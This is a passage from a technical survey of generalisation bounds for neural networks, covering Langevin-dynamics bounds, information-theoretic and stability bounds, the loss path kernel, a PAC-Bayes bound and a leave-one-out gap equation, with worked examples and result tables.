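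| MNIST (fully connected) | 0.88 | 600 | 68 | 45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.71 | 599 | 83 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.89 | 20,754 | 4,113 | 72 |

The bound of Li and colleagues is vacuous in all four cases, but it ranks them almost correctly, with only two nearly equal values swapped. The bound of Negrea and colleagues is 5 to 12 times smaller, and a better constant accounts for a factor of almost three. On CIFAR-10, the observer's error fell almost to zero after about 600 steps, and the bound of Haghifam and colleagues levelled off. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the observer did only slightly better than chance, so the bound stayed close to that of Negrea and colleagues. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the observer still guesses poorly early in training, so large differences between the candidates' gradients at that stage can inflate the bound.

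Banerjee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics*, prove a bound that has a 1/n rate for small batches and depends on the gradient discrepancy, the squared difference between the gradients of a training example and of the example that replaces it. The bound holds on average, and an appendix gives a high-probability version. The step size must still be small relative to the noise, but the limit depends on the largest difference between two examples' gradients at the current weights rather than on a worst case over all weights. The theorem also covers non-Gaussian noise.

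Banerjee and colleagues repeated the random-label test on 10,000 MNIST digits, randomising up to 60 per cent of the labels. All the networks reached almost zero training error. The gradient discrepancy, the bound and the measured test error all rose with the share of random labels, and the bound remained valid.

Measures of disagreement are much smaller than squared gradient norms in these papers. Negrea and colleagues report a factor of 100 to 10,000, partly because the incoherence is zero whenever a small batch does not contain the held-out example. Banerjee and colleagues report the same range for the discrepancy, which is harder to explain because the expected discrepancy cannot be smaller than the gradient variance. For the mean squared norm to be a hundred times the discrepancy, the squared average gradient would have to be about a hundred times the variance, giving a noise scale of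 0.01. At the noise scales that Aach and colleagues measured for image classifiers, which reached tens of thousands, the two kinds of bound would contain nearly the same number. One possible explanation for the gap is that heavy added noise keeps the weights where most examples have similar gradients. Another is that a few examples account for most of the variance and small samples of pairs tend to miss them.

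| Source | In place of the gradient norm | Rate in n | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, stability | worst-case constant L | 1/n | on average |
| Mou and colleagues, data-free prior | norm of the gradient that training follows | 1/√n | with high probability |
| Pensia and colleagues | worst-case constant L | 1/√n | on average, or with high probability |
| Li and colleagues | mean squared per-example norm (kept) | 1/n | on average |
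| Negrea and colleagues | distance from the other examples' average gradient | 1/n full-batch, 1/√(bn) with batches | on average |
| Haghifam and colleagues | difference between two candidates' gradients, times the error of a guess | 1/n, full-batch | on average |
| Banerjee and colleagues | difference between two examples' gradients | 1/n | on average, or with high probability |

### When the noise vanishes

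All of these bounds grow without limit as the noise shrinks. In the worked example, making σ sixty times smaller raises the bound from 0.0167 to 1. Even the observer of Haghifam and colleagues does not prevent this growth, because at the first step it has no earlier path to learn from. Ordinary SGD has no added noise, so the bounds are infinite and the theorems give no guarantee for it.

This growth comes from the method of proof. The KL divergence measures how easily two distributions can be told apart, regardless of whether the networks drawn from them make different predictions. If two noiseless runs end at weights that differ only in the tenth decimal place, their KL divergence is infinite, although their losses may be practically the same. Networks trained without added noise can generalise well, so the measured gap does not grow with the bound.

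Adding more noise is not a solution by itself, because it makes the training loss harder to reduce. Banerjee and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for SGLD with an error term proportional to the number of weights times (σ/γ)², where γ is the step size. In their experiments with a noisy version of sign-SGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, more noise tightened the bound but made the network worse.

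### Bounds that stay finite over long training

A separate problem is that the bound of Li and colleagues keeps growing with the number of steps unless the gradients shrink. It treats a difference introduced at the first step as if it lasted for ever, whereas noise can gradually erase it. Li and colleagues prove a bound that takes this into account for continuous-time Langevin training with weight decay of strength λ. Here τ is the inverse temperature, which is large when the noise is weak, and the noise variance per step is 2γ/τ. If C limits both the loss and the training objective before weight decay, then

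rate of change of KL ≤ 2τL²/n² − (λ/e^(8τC)) × KL

The replaced example adds divergence at a constant rate, while the noise and weight decay remove it in proportion to how much is already there. The divergence therefore levels off, much as the distance between runs does for strongly convex losses. However long training lasts, the expected gap is at most

(2e^(4τC) CL/n) × √(τ/λ)

Another of their theorems has a limit of 8τC²/n for very long training, and this limit does not include a gradient norm. For C = 1, τ = 1 and 60,000 examples, it is 0.00013.

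Realistic noise is much weaker than that. In the MNIST experiment on 10,000 digits, τ was about 17,000 at the start of training, so the factor e^(4τC) was roughly e^67,000. The limit of 8τC²/n does not apply, because that theorem requires n to exceed 8τC, which is about 133,000 examples. The data-free bound of Mou and colleagues also stays finite when training includes weight decay, and it avoids the exponential factor, but it still grows with τ and shrinks only as 1/√n.

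Later work relaxed the assumptions. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, proved a bound that Banerjee and colleagues summarise as being of the order of 1/n + √(ηd), where η is the step size and d the number of weights. For this bound to shrink like 1/n, the step size must shrink like 1/(n²d). For 60,000 examples and the 930,000-weight network, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, up to a constant. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, proved bounds that go to zero as n grows, for any number of steps and even with a fixed step size. They assume that the loss is smooth and dissipative, meaning that far from the origin, gradient steps move the weights back towards it.

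Some analyses of long training rely on mixing, meaning that the distribution of the weights eventually stops depending on where training started. Negrea and colleagues suspect that SGLD does not mix in practice. If they are right, these analyses may not describe real runs. The time scale in the theorem behind the 8τC²/n limit supports their suspicion. With C = 1, λ = 1 and τ = 10, which is still far more noise than in the MNIST experiment, the influence of the starting distribution fades only after a training time of about e⁴⁰, or 2 × 10¹⁷.

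## What can be proved for ordinary training, without added noise?

The Langevin bounds do not cover gradient descent and SGD as people normally run them, without added noise, but at least three other proofs do. One adds noise only in the analysis, another compares two noiseless runs, and a third measures how varied a set of functions training could have produced. The resulting bounds all contain sums of gradient norms or gradient variances over the training path, usually combined with another quantity, such as the curvature at the final weights or the fall in training loss.

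### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, imagine a noisy copy of the weights alongside ordinary SGD. At each step t, the copy takes the same gradient step as the real weights and also receives Gaussian noise of variance σₜ² in each weight. The gradients are computed at the real weights, so the noise never affects training. At the end, the copy equals the real weights plus Gaussian noise whose variance in each weight is the sum of all the σₜ².

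Because the copy is noisy, the method of Pensia and colleagues gives a finite bound on its gap. A correction for the effect of the blur on the loss then turns this into a bound for the real weights:

expected gap ≤ √( (4R²/n) Σₜ (ηₜ/σₜ)² E[Vₜ + Dₜ] ) + |F|

- R measures how widely the loss varies between examples, and ηₜ is the step size.
- Vₜ is the mean squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss.
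- Dₜ is the mean squared change in the gradient of the expected loss when the weights receive all the noise accumulated so far.
- F is the amount that the final blur adds to the training loss, minus the amount it adds to the loss on new data.

Weak noise makes the first term large. Strong noise makes Dₜ and F large but, unlike in Langevin training, does not harm the training loss. The bound holds for every noise level at once, so the best one can be chosen afterwards without retraining. The noise levels and the step sizes must not depend on the path that training takes.

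For a batch of b fresh examples, Vₜ is the gradient variance divided by b. The bound therefore improves with larger batches, although Neu and colleagues acknowledge that larger batches often do worse in practice. They also say their analysis does not explain why SGD reaches weights where these quantities are small.

For smooth losses and a single pass over the data, how fast the bound shrinks as the number of training examples n grows depends on the batch size and step size. With small batches and the classic step size of order 1/√n, it does not shrink. Steps of order 1/n give a rate of n^(−1/3). Batches of about √n examples with steps of order 1/√n give a rate of 1/√n. These bounds also grow with the number of weights, because the blur affects every weight equally.

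Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove Dₜ, which tends to grow during training as the imagined noise accumulates. They measure each batch gradient's distance from a fixed vector, the gradient averaged over both examples and training runs, and call the mean squared distance the gradient dispersion. It is usually somewhat larger than Vₜ, but the two are close near a minimum.

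Without Dₜ, the best noise level has a simple formula. If σ is the same at every step, the first term is proportional to 1/σ and the blur's effect on the loss is proportional to σ². Minimising the sum gives

expected gap ≤ (3/2) × ( (R²T/n) × Σₜ ηₜ² × dispersionₜ × trace of H )^(1/3)

where T is the number of steps and the trace of H is the total curvature at the final weights, added up over all directions. The formula assumes that blurring the final weights does not lower the expected loss. With everything else fixed, doubling n lowers the bound by 21 per cent. Halving every gradient lowers it by 37 per cent, provided the curvature stays the same.

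Wang and Mao tested this formula on a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, and on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of the networks and the share of random labels, using the same share in the training and test sets. The bound followed the measured gap in both cases, and it fell as the networks became wider. Changing the learning rate or the batch size moved the gradient and curvature parts of the bound in opposite directions, so the formula does not provide a simple rule for choosing either.

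They also tracked the dispersion during training on partly random labels. It fell while the networks learned the real pattern, rose when they began to memorise the random labels, and fell again once they had memorised them. A low value at one point in training can therefore occur before or after a network memorises the random labels, but a sum over the training path includes the rise in between.

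*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows that bounds based on mutual information can miss guarantees that other methods provide. It studies convex losses with bounded gradients and weights confined to a bounded region. With n training examples and about n² small steps, full-batch gradient descent comes within order 1/√n of the lowest achievable expected loss, which is the best possible worst-case rate. Uniform stability is enough to prove this. The paper constructs convex problems on which mutual-information bounds cannot prove it, because the final weights contain too much information about the training set.

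Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights in the proof does not help, even when the noise level is tuned to the data source, because noise strong enough to hide the training set changes the loss too much. The paper concludes that this technique may also be a poor tool for studying deep learning. Its examples are worst cases, so the bound could still be useful on ordinary data. It also uses noise of equal strength in every direction, while Neu and colleagues have a version that allows more noise in directions where the loss is flat.

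### Comparing two full-batch runs

Stability arguments need no noise, but for non-convex losses Hardt and colleagues could only make them work for SGD. Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, prove bounds for full-batch gradient descent that use the gradients along the path in place of the worst-case constant L. They assume only that the loss is β-smooth and never negative. The gradients enter through a quantity they call the path error:

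P = Σₜ ηₜ E‖gᵢ‖²

This is the accumulated squared gradient norm, with each step weighted by its size. For convex losses and steps of at most 1/(2β), the distance between two runs that differ in one example is at most the summed lengths of the pushes (ηₜ/n)(gᵢ − g′). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average squared distance ≤ (4P/n²) × Σ ηₜ

To convert distance into a gap, they use the same idea as Lei and Ying, that an example with a small loss must have a small gradient. The result is

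expected gap ≤ (4/n) × √(2β × final training loss × P × Σ ηₜ) + (8β/n²) × P × Σ ηₜ

For example, if β = 10 and training takes 2,000 steps of size 0.05 on 60,000 examples, with a mean squared gradient norm of 1 and a final training loss of 0.01, then P is 2,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 100 and the bound is about 0.003. Halving the gradient norms would halve the first term and quarter the second. If the training loss reaches zero, only the second term remains, and with P fixed it shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

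For non-convex losses, the shared examples can drive the runs apart. Nikolakakis and colleagues limit this with step sizes of at most C/t, where q = βC must be below 1. Their bound is then

expected gap ≤ (4√3 (eT)^q / n) × √(final training loss × P) + (12 (eT)^(2q) / n²) × P

This bound needs no limit on the gradients, but it still requires very small steps. With q = 1/2 and the curvature of 1,692 that Kuzborskij and Lampert measured on MNIST, the step sizes over 10,000 updates add up to less than 0.003, which is smaller than a single ordinary step size of 0.01.

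Larger steps do not fit the smoothness assumption either. The proofs need the largest curvature to be at most 1/η, where η is the step size, but Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, cite work showing that it hovers just above 2/η in full-batch training. Their own bound avoids assuming smoothness by using the training loss accumulated along the training path, and it contains no gradient norm.

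Nothing in the theory for the convex case indicates that good generalisation requires random batches. With constant step sizes, the full-batch bounds on expected loss reach order 1/√n after √n steps, whereas Lei and Ying's result for SGD takes n steps. But each full-batch step processes n examples, so full-batch training does not take less computation overall.

### The loss path kernel

Chen and colleagues combine stability with a measure of how many different functions training could have produced. Their main theorem is about gradient flow, the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. In gradient flow, the weights move at velocity −ḡ.

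Take any example z, whether or not it is in the training set. As the weights move, its loss changes at the rate

−∇ℓ(w, z)·ḡ = −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, z)·gᵢ

Training on zᵢ therefore lowers the loss on z when their gradients point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposite directions. Adding up these changes from time 0 to time T gives an exact formula for the final loss:

ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w₀, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ)

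K(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(w(t), z)·∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt

The function K is the loss path kernel. A kernel measures the similarity between two examples as the dot product of their feature vectors. Here, an example's feature vector is the whole history of its gradient during training.

A standard bound for functions of this form uses the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions. Each training example is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity measures how well the values of the best-matching function in the set agree with those signs. If the set can match random signs well, some of its functions can also fit a training set by luck.

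Suppose each function in the set is the dot product of the features with a coefficient vector of length at most B. The best agreement is then B/n times the length of the signed sum of the n feature vectors. On average over random signs, the dot products between different examples cancel in the squared length, leaving only each example's product with itself:

complexity ≤ (B/n) × √( Σᵢ K(zᵢ, zᵢ) )

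Since K(zᵢ, zᵢ) is the integral of ‖gᵢ‖² over training, the bound contains the per-example norms.

The average gradient determines B. Apart from its sign, the coefficient vector is the history of ḡ, so its squared length is the integral of ‖ḡ‖². Under gradient flow, the training loss falls at exactly the rate ‖ḡ‖², so B² is the total fall in training loss. The generalisation gap is at most twice the complexity plus some further terms, which gives the leading term of the theorem:

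Γ = (2/n) × √(fall in training loss) × √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖gᵢ‖² dt )

Suppose a two-class classifier starts by giving each class a probability of one half, so that its logistic loss is 0.69, and training brings the loss close to zero. The square root of this fall in loss is about 0.83. If the integral of the squared gradient norm averages 10 per example and n is 4,000, the sum is 40,000 and its square root is 200, so Γ is (2/4,000) × 0.83 × 200 = 0.083. With 1,000 examples and the same average integral, Γ is 0.166. Doubling the length of every gradient, with the same fall in loss, would also double Γ.

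In terms of the gradient noise scale, the same formula is

Γ = 2 × fall in training loss × √( (1 + noise scale)/n )

Here the noise scale is the variance integrated over training, divided by the integral of ‖ḡ‖². In the worked example it is about 13.5. Γ is smaller than the fall in training loss only if n > 4(1 + noise scale). At a noise scale of 10,000, this requires more than 40,000 examples.

### From the leading term to a theorem

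The standard complexity bound applies to a set of functions fixed before anyone sees the data, but K depends on the training set. The set of functions must therefore include those that other training sets would have produced. In an earlier version of the argument, this required the largest kernel over all possible training sets, which nobody could compute. That version also added a correction under the square root that could be as large as n².

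Chen and colleagues use stability to make the set smaller. Replacing one training example moves the weights by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the gradients along the path change only slightly, and so does K. Kernels from different training sets are then close to one another with high probability. This allows them to calculate Γ from the actual training set alone. With probability at least 1 − δ,

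gap ≤ Γ + remainder + 3√( ln(4n/δ)/(2n) )

The last term is needed for the guarantee to hold with high probability. For 4,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence it is 0.12, more than the 0.083 from Γ. The guarantee in the worked example is therefore 0.20 plus the remainder.

The remainder comes from the stability argument. For non-convex losses, it grows exponentially with training time at first; later, a cruder estimate of order √(T/n) applies. The table gives the order of the remainder for these losses, ignoring constants and logarithms.

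| Training time T | T when n = 4,000 | Order of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| constant | fixed | n^(−3/4) |
| ln √n | 4.1 | n^(−1/2) |
| √n | 63 | n^(−1/4) |
| n | 4,000 | constant |

In the first row, the remainder shrinks faster than Γ as the dataset grows. Beyond the second row, the remainder can be as large as the worst-case value of Γ, which is of order L√(T/n). Small measured gradients then no longer ensure a small bound, because the remainder does not depend on them. Short training can still be enough if the training loss falls exponentially, because the loss then comes within about 1/√n of its minimum in a time proportional to ln √n.

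The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth, has bounded gradients, and lies between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy and logistic loss have no upper limit, so they do not meet the last condition. The constants L and β do not appear in Γ, but they affect the remainder.

### What the kernel experiments measured

Chen and colleagues plotted Γ alone against the measured gap. They first trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden units to tell cats from dogs, using 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, logistic loss and full-batch gradient descent. Both Γ and the gap rose and then levelled off. For comparison, an older bound based on the norms of the weight matrices came to 12,557.

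This run took 8,000 steps of size 0.01, so its training time was 80, which is about twenty times ln √n and longer than √n. Even without its unknown constant, a remainder of order √(80/4,000) = 0.14 would be larger than Γ in the worked example. The agreement between the curves is evidence that Γ is a good indicator of the gap, but the theorem does not guarantee the gap for this run.

They then randomised some of the labels in the same task. Both the gap and Γ increased with the share of random labels. A count of weights can't account for the larger gap because it doesn't depend on the labels.

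The largest experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers, trained by SGD on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 50 passes in batches of 128. For SGD, the leading term is a sum with one part for each batch. Each part is 2/n times the product of two square roots. The first is the root of the integral, over the time spent on that batch, of the squared norm of the batch's average gradient. The second is the root of the same integral for a single example's gradient, summed over all n examples.

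This version of Γ also followed the gap, including late in training, when the networks overfitted. Two-layer networks trained by SGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST gave similar results. The theorem for SGD has a remainder of order T/√n, where T is the number of batches. The ResNet-18 run used about 19,550 batches, while √n is about 224, so the remainder is far too large for a useful guarantee.

Chen and colleagues suggest monitoring Γ during training to decide when to stop, because computing Γ needs no test data. This relies on the correlation they observed and requires the gradients of all training examples, or a good estimate of their mean squared norm, throughout training.

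### Adding up the gap step by step

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, arrive at nearly the same quantity. They write the final gap as the sum of its changes over the training steps, and bound each change using the gradients at that step. The part of their bound that depends on the path is

(2/√n) × Σₜ (fall in training loss at step t) × √(1 + noise scale at step t)

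For small full-batch steps, this equals Γ if the noise scale stays constant, and is smaller if it varies.

The full bound multiplies this sum by two more factors. The first comes from the main assumption, that the gradient of the expected loss is never more than γ times as long as the average training gradient. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ratio of the two lengths stayed close to 1 until the training loss was small, then rose. The assumption fails when a network fits its training data perfectly, because the average training gradient is then zero and the gradient of the expected loss usually is not.

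The second factor is the largest value during training of a ratio that Fu and colleagues call V. It compares the average gradient with the difference between the gradient sums of two random parts of the training set, each divided by n. They treat V as independent of n, but it depends on n if each example is equally likely to fall in either part. The two sums then nearly cancel, and their difference has a mean squared length of (1/n²) Σ ‖gᵢ‖². This makes V at least √(n/(1 + noise scale)), and the √n cancels the 1/√n in front of the sum. However large the dataset, the full bound is never smaller than 2γ times the total fall in training loss.

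Another term, proportional to the largest step size, also need not shrink as n grows. On a small linear problem with 100 training examples, the measured gap was 1.49. The full bound was 3.62, and the bound of Hardt and colleagues was 4.04.

The experiments on deep networks left out γ and V and used only the sum over the path. For VGG13, a 13-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this sum followed the generalisation gap through most of training. It also rose with the share of random labels and tracked the effect of the learning rate when that rate was small. As with Γ, the experiments support the gradient quantity better than the theorem does.

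### A gradient norm in a PAC-Bayes bound

Gat, Adi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, use a different gradient. A PAC-Bayes bound concerns networks whose weights come from a random distribution Q, chosen after training, and compares Q with a prior P, chosen before. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + (1/λ) × [ C + KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ) ]

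where λ is a constant fixed in advance. C measures how far the training loss of networks drawn from P tends to fall below their expected loss. Most proofs control C by assuming that the loss has an upper limit. Gat and colleagues use a log-Sobolev inequality instead, which limits how much a function of Gaussian variables can fluctuate if its gradient is small on average.

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, so its bound contains the input gradient and gives no evidence about weight gradients. C also depends on networks drawn from the prior, before any training.

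If λ = n, the KL term shrinks as 1/n, but the part of the bound that contains the input gradient does not shrink. With this choice, Gat and colleagues report a bound of 0.04 on MNIST, against 0.41 for the best earlier bound in their comparison, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, against 4.81. The proof assumes that the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that the loss is balanced across classes. Deeper networks had smaller input gradients and a smaller C. Gat and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, and note that a network with vanishing gradients cannot fit its training data.

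The table compares the bounds. The rates hold the gradient quantities fixed as n grows, which real training need not do.

| Source | Main assumptions | Gradient quantity | Rate in n | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and colleagues | loss not too variable between examples; smooth loss and one pass for the rates | variance of batch gradients, plus sensitivity to noise | n^(−1/3) or 1/√n, depending on batch and step size | on average |
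| Wang and Mao | as above, without smoothness; blurring the final weights does not lower the expected loss | gradient dispersion, times final curvature | n^(−1/3) | on average |
| Nikolakakis and colleagues, convex | smooth loss, steps at most 1/(2β) | squared per-example norms, weighted by step size | 1/n | on average |
| Nikolakakis and colleagues, non-convex | smooth loss, steps at most C/t | squared per-example norms, weighted by step size | 1/n for a fixed number of steps | on average |
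| Chen and colleagues | smooth loss between 0 and 1, bounded gradients, infinitesimal steps | squared per-example norms over training time, times the fall in loss | 1/√n, for short training if the loss is non-convex | with high probability |
| Fu and colleagues | small steps; expected gradient at most γ times the training gradient | fall in loss, weighted by the noise scale | 1/√n for the path sum, none for the full bound | on average |
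| Gat and colleagues | Gaussian inputs in each class, random weights | squared norm of the input gradient | 1/√n if λ = √n | with high probability |

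## What does the gradient norm leave out?

A sum of squared gradient norms over the training path usually overstates the generalisation gap. The sum counts every early weight update in full, even though later training partly undoes it. It also doesn't account for agreement between examples. If many examples pull the weights in the same direction, removing one changes little, even if its gradient is large.

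### An equation for the gap

Yang and Chaudhari derive an equation that accounts for both effects. They compare a network trained on all n examples with networks that each train on the same data minus one example. All the runs start from the same weights and follow gradient flow. Write w for the weights of the full run and w₋ᵢ for the weights of the run without example i. The leave-one-out gap is

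D = (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(w₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ) ]

As in the argument about replacing one example, D stands in for the generalisation gap. Averaged over training sets, D lies between the gap for n examples and the gap for n − 1 if the gap is never negative and adding data never raises the expected loss or lowers the expected training loss.

To see how D changes during training, let ḡ₋ᵢ be the average gradient of the n − 1 examples other than zᵢ. In the full run, the loss on zᵢ changes at the rate −gᵢ·ḡ. In the other run it changes at the rate −gᵢ·ḡ₋ᵢ, with both gradients taken at w₋ᵢ. Subtracting the two rates, and adding and subtracting gᵢ·ḡ₋ᵢ at w, gives the rate of change of the difference in loss:

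gᵢ·(ḡ − ḡ₋ᵢ) at w − [ gᵢ·ḡ₋ᵢ at w₋ᵢ − gᵢ·ḡ₋ᵢ at w ]

The part before the square bracket is the effect of training on zᵢ or not, starting from the same weights. Since ḡ − ḡ₋ᵢ = (gᵢ − ḡ)/(n − 1), its average over the examples is the gradient variance divided by n − 1. The bracket is the effect of training on the same n − 1 examples from two different places. Yang and Chaudhari divide its average by D and call the result the contraction factor, c. The equation is then

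dD/dt = gradient variance/(n − 1) − c × D

Its solution is

D(t) = ∫₀ᵗ [ gradient variance at time s/(n − 1) ] × exp(−∫ₛᵗ c(u) du) ds

The exponential is the fraction of the gap added at time s that remains at time t. If c is zero throughout, all of it remains, and D is the accumulated gradient variance divided by n − 1. A positive c makes the gap smaller than this value.

The equation holds for any differentiable loss, convex or not, because c is defined as whatever number makes it true. Its usefulness therefore depends on how c behaves, and the derivation does not guarantee that c is positive.

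### Estimating a mean

The simplest case with contraction has a single weight w and the loss ½(w − z)², so training estimates the mean of the data. Start at w = 0. The gradient on each example is w − z, so the gradient variance equals the variance of the data throughout training. The curvature is 1 everywhere, which makes c equal to 1, up to a correction of order 1/n. The equation becomes dD/dt ≈ variance/(n − 1) − D, with the solution

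D ≈ (1 − e^(−t)) × variance/(n − 1)

With 101 examples, calculating D directly from the two sets of weights gives the same result to within half a per cent. The table also uses 101 examples, with a variance of 4.

| Training time | Leave-one-out gap | Sum without contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 4.00 |

The gap levels off at 0.04, while the sum without contraction is ten times too large at t = 10 and keeps growing. The examples' gradients continue to differ, so each example keeps pushing the weight towards itself. But the other examples pull the weight back, so the effect of each push fades almost completely within a few units of time.

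The squared gradient norm can be much further off than the variance. If the data have a mean of zero, the accumulated squared norm at t = 10 is 40. Adding 30 to every data point leaves the generalisation gap unchanged but raises the accumulated squared norm to 490, because all the gradients share a large common part until the weight reaches the new mean.

### What sets the contraction in a network

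For a network, c is approximately a weighted average of curvatures when the runs are close together. The main term, for each example, is

(gᵢ · H₋ᵢ d) / (gᵢ · d)

where d is the difference between the weights of the two runs and H₋ᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on the other examples. If d points in a direction of curvature h, this ratio is h. A smaller term contains the curvature of the removed example's own loss.

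Yang and Chaudhari measured these quantities on a fully connected network trained on 50,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They left out 100 images at a time, rather than one, to get a clearer signal, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The contraction factor was positive for most of training, and the main term accounted for most of its value. The negative curvature that worst-case proofs have to allow for did not dominate in this experiment.

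Both the contraction factor and the gradient variance fell during training. The contraction weakened partly because training quickly erases differences between the runs in steep directions and leaves those in flat directions, so the remaining difference lies increasingly in directions of low curvature.

This can make a small gradient variance misleading. Yang and Chaudhari solve the equation for linear regression with p random input features and n examples, where p and n are both very large. When the label noise has variance 1 and there are fewer features than examples, the quantities settle at the values below.

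| Features per example, p/n | Gradient variance/(n − 1) | Contraction factor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 4.95 |

For the same number of examples, the larger model ends with about a third of the smaller model's gradient variance but more than six times its gap. The larger model fits its training data more closely, so its gradients are smaller, but it has almost no contraction to erase the influence of any one example. As p/n approaches 1, the gap grows without limit. Above 1, both the variance and the contraction decay exponentially, and the gap is finite again. These results match earlier exact calculations for linear regression.

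The architecture can affect both terms. In a small model of attention, which language models use to weigh the parts of their input, a fixed share of the input tokens carries the class label and the rest are background. Yang and Chaudhari prove that making the attention trainable makes the gradient variance decay faster. It also strengthens the contraction late in training, as long as the leave-one-out gap stays positive.

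### Two points and the effective Gram matrix

Suppose the data source produces only two examples, each with probability one half, with orthogonal inputs of length 1. A linear model starting from zero learns each example independently of the other. If the training set contains both, the trained model fits both, so the gap is zero. The model fails only if all n draws give the same example, which happens with probability 2^(−(n−1)). With labels of size 1 and squared loss, the expected gap after training is 2^(−(n+1)), or about 0.0000005 for n = 20.

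For a training set with ten copies of each example, the accumulated gradient variance divided by n − 1 is 1/38, or about 0.026, roughly 50,000 times the expected gap. The contraction factor is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.47 for n = 20. It stays there after the gradients have vanished, so the gap shrinks to zero. If one copy is missing, the model learns the same thing from the other nine, only slightly more slowly.

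The effective Gram matrix extends this analysis to general networks. The residual of an example is the derivative of its loss with respect to the network's output, which for squared loss is the prediction minus the target. Each example's weight gradient is its residual multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient variance is therefore a quadratic function of the residuals. The residuals at any time are in turn a linear function of the initial residuals, if we treat the path of the weights as given. Substituting both facts into the solution for D gives

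D(t) = r₀ᵀ K r₀

where r₀ is the list of initial residuals divided by √n. The matrix K, the effective Gram matrix, combines the gradient geometry along the whole path with the contraction. Its eigenvalues are never negative. In terms of them,

D(t) = ‖r₀‖² × Σₖ (k-th eigenvalue) × (share of ‖r₀‖² in the k-th direction)

The gap is small if the initial errors lie mostly in directions with small eigenvalues. In the two-point example, these errors lie entirely in directions whose eigenvalues shrink to zero.

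Yang and Chaudhari tested this on 2,000 MNIST images, training one network with true labels and another with random labels to the same final residual norm. With true labels, 87 per cent of the initial residual lay in the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest eigenvalues, compared with 8 per cent with random labels. The average eigenvalue was also lower with true labels (3.3 against 5.1). The initial residuals had almost the same length in both runs, so the difference in the gap came from their direction and from K.

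K is not available before training, since it depends on the path of the weights, and that path depends on the labels.

### How accurate the estimates are

The table gives some of their results for cross-entropy loss. One estimate integrates the equation with the measured gradient variance, and the other reconstructs the variance from the initial residuals, as the Gram matrix does. All tasks have two classes, and for CIFAR-10 each class combines five of the original ten. "FC" is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, "WRN" is a small residual convolutional network, and "ViT" is a small vision transformer, an attention-based image classifier.

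| Network and data | Examples | Training loss | Measured gap | Estimate from the equation | Estimate from the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC, MNIST | 100 | 0.119 | 0.262 | 0.243 | 0.274 |
| FC, MNIST | 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.147 | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| FC, MNIST | 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| FC, MNIST, trained longer | 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| FC, MNIST, random labels | 2,000 | 0.046 | 1.372 | 1.532 | 0.501 |
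| FC, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.052 | 0.751 | 0.825 | 0.695 |
| FC, CIFAR-10, stopped early | 2,000 | 0.516 | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10, stopped early | 2,000 | 0.514 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, stopped early | 2,000 | 0.512 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

The estimate from the equation is within about 21 per cent of the measured gap in every row except the last, the vision transformer. Retraining that network without some of the images gave a leave-out gap of 0.041, so the error came from the numerical integration. On five synthetic datasets, the estimates were 13 to 51 per cent too low. The integration worked well on these datasets, but the leave-out gap was smaller than the measured gap.

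The Gram-matrix estimate is less reliable. It is about twice the measured gap for the convolutional network and just over a third of the gap for random labels. It is still far higher for the random-label run than for the run with true labels.

In Yang and Chaudhari's main comparison, the relative errors in test loss are only 1 to 18 per cent, but the test loss includes the training loss, which is already known. For the convolutional network, the error in test loss is 1.4 per cent, while the equation overestimates the gap between training and test loss by 21 per cent. The networks in the architecture comparison had also barely begun to learn, with a training loss of about 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

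The estimates are much closer than the bounds in earlier sections, but they require far more information. Measuring the contraction factor takes about a hundred extra training runs, each with some examples left out. The losses from those runs give the leave-out gap directly, so the equation is better for explaining a gap than for predicting one with little computation.

### The classical formula for the end of training

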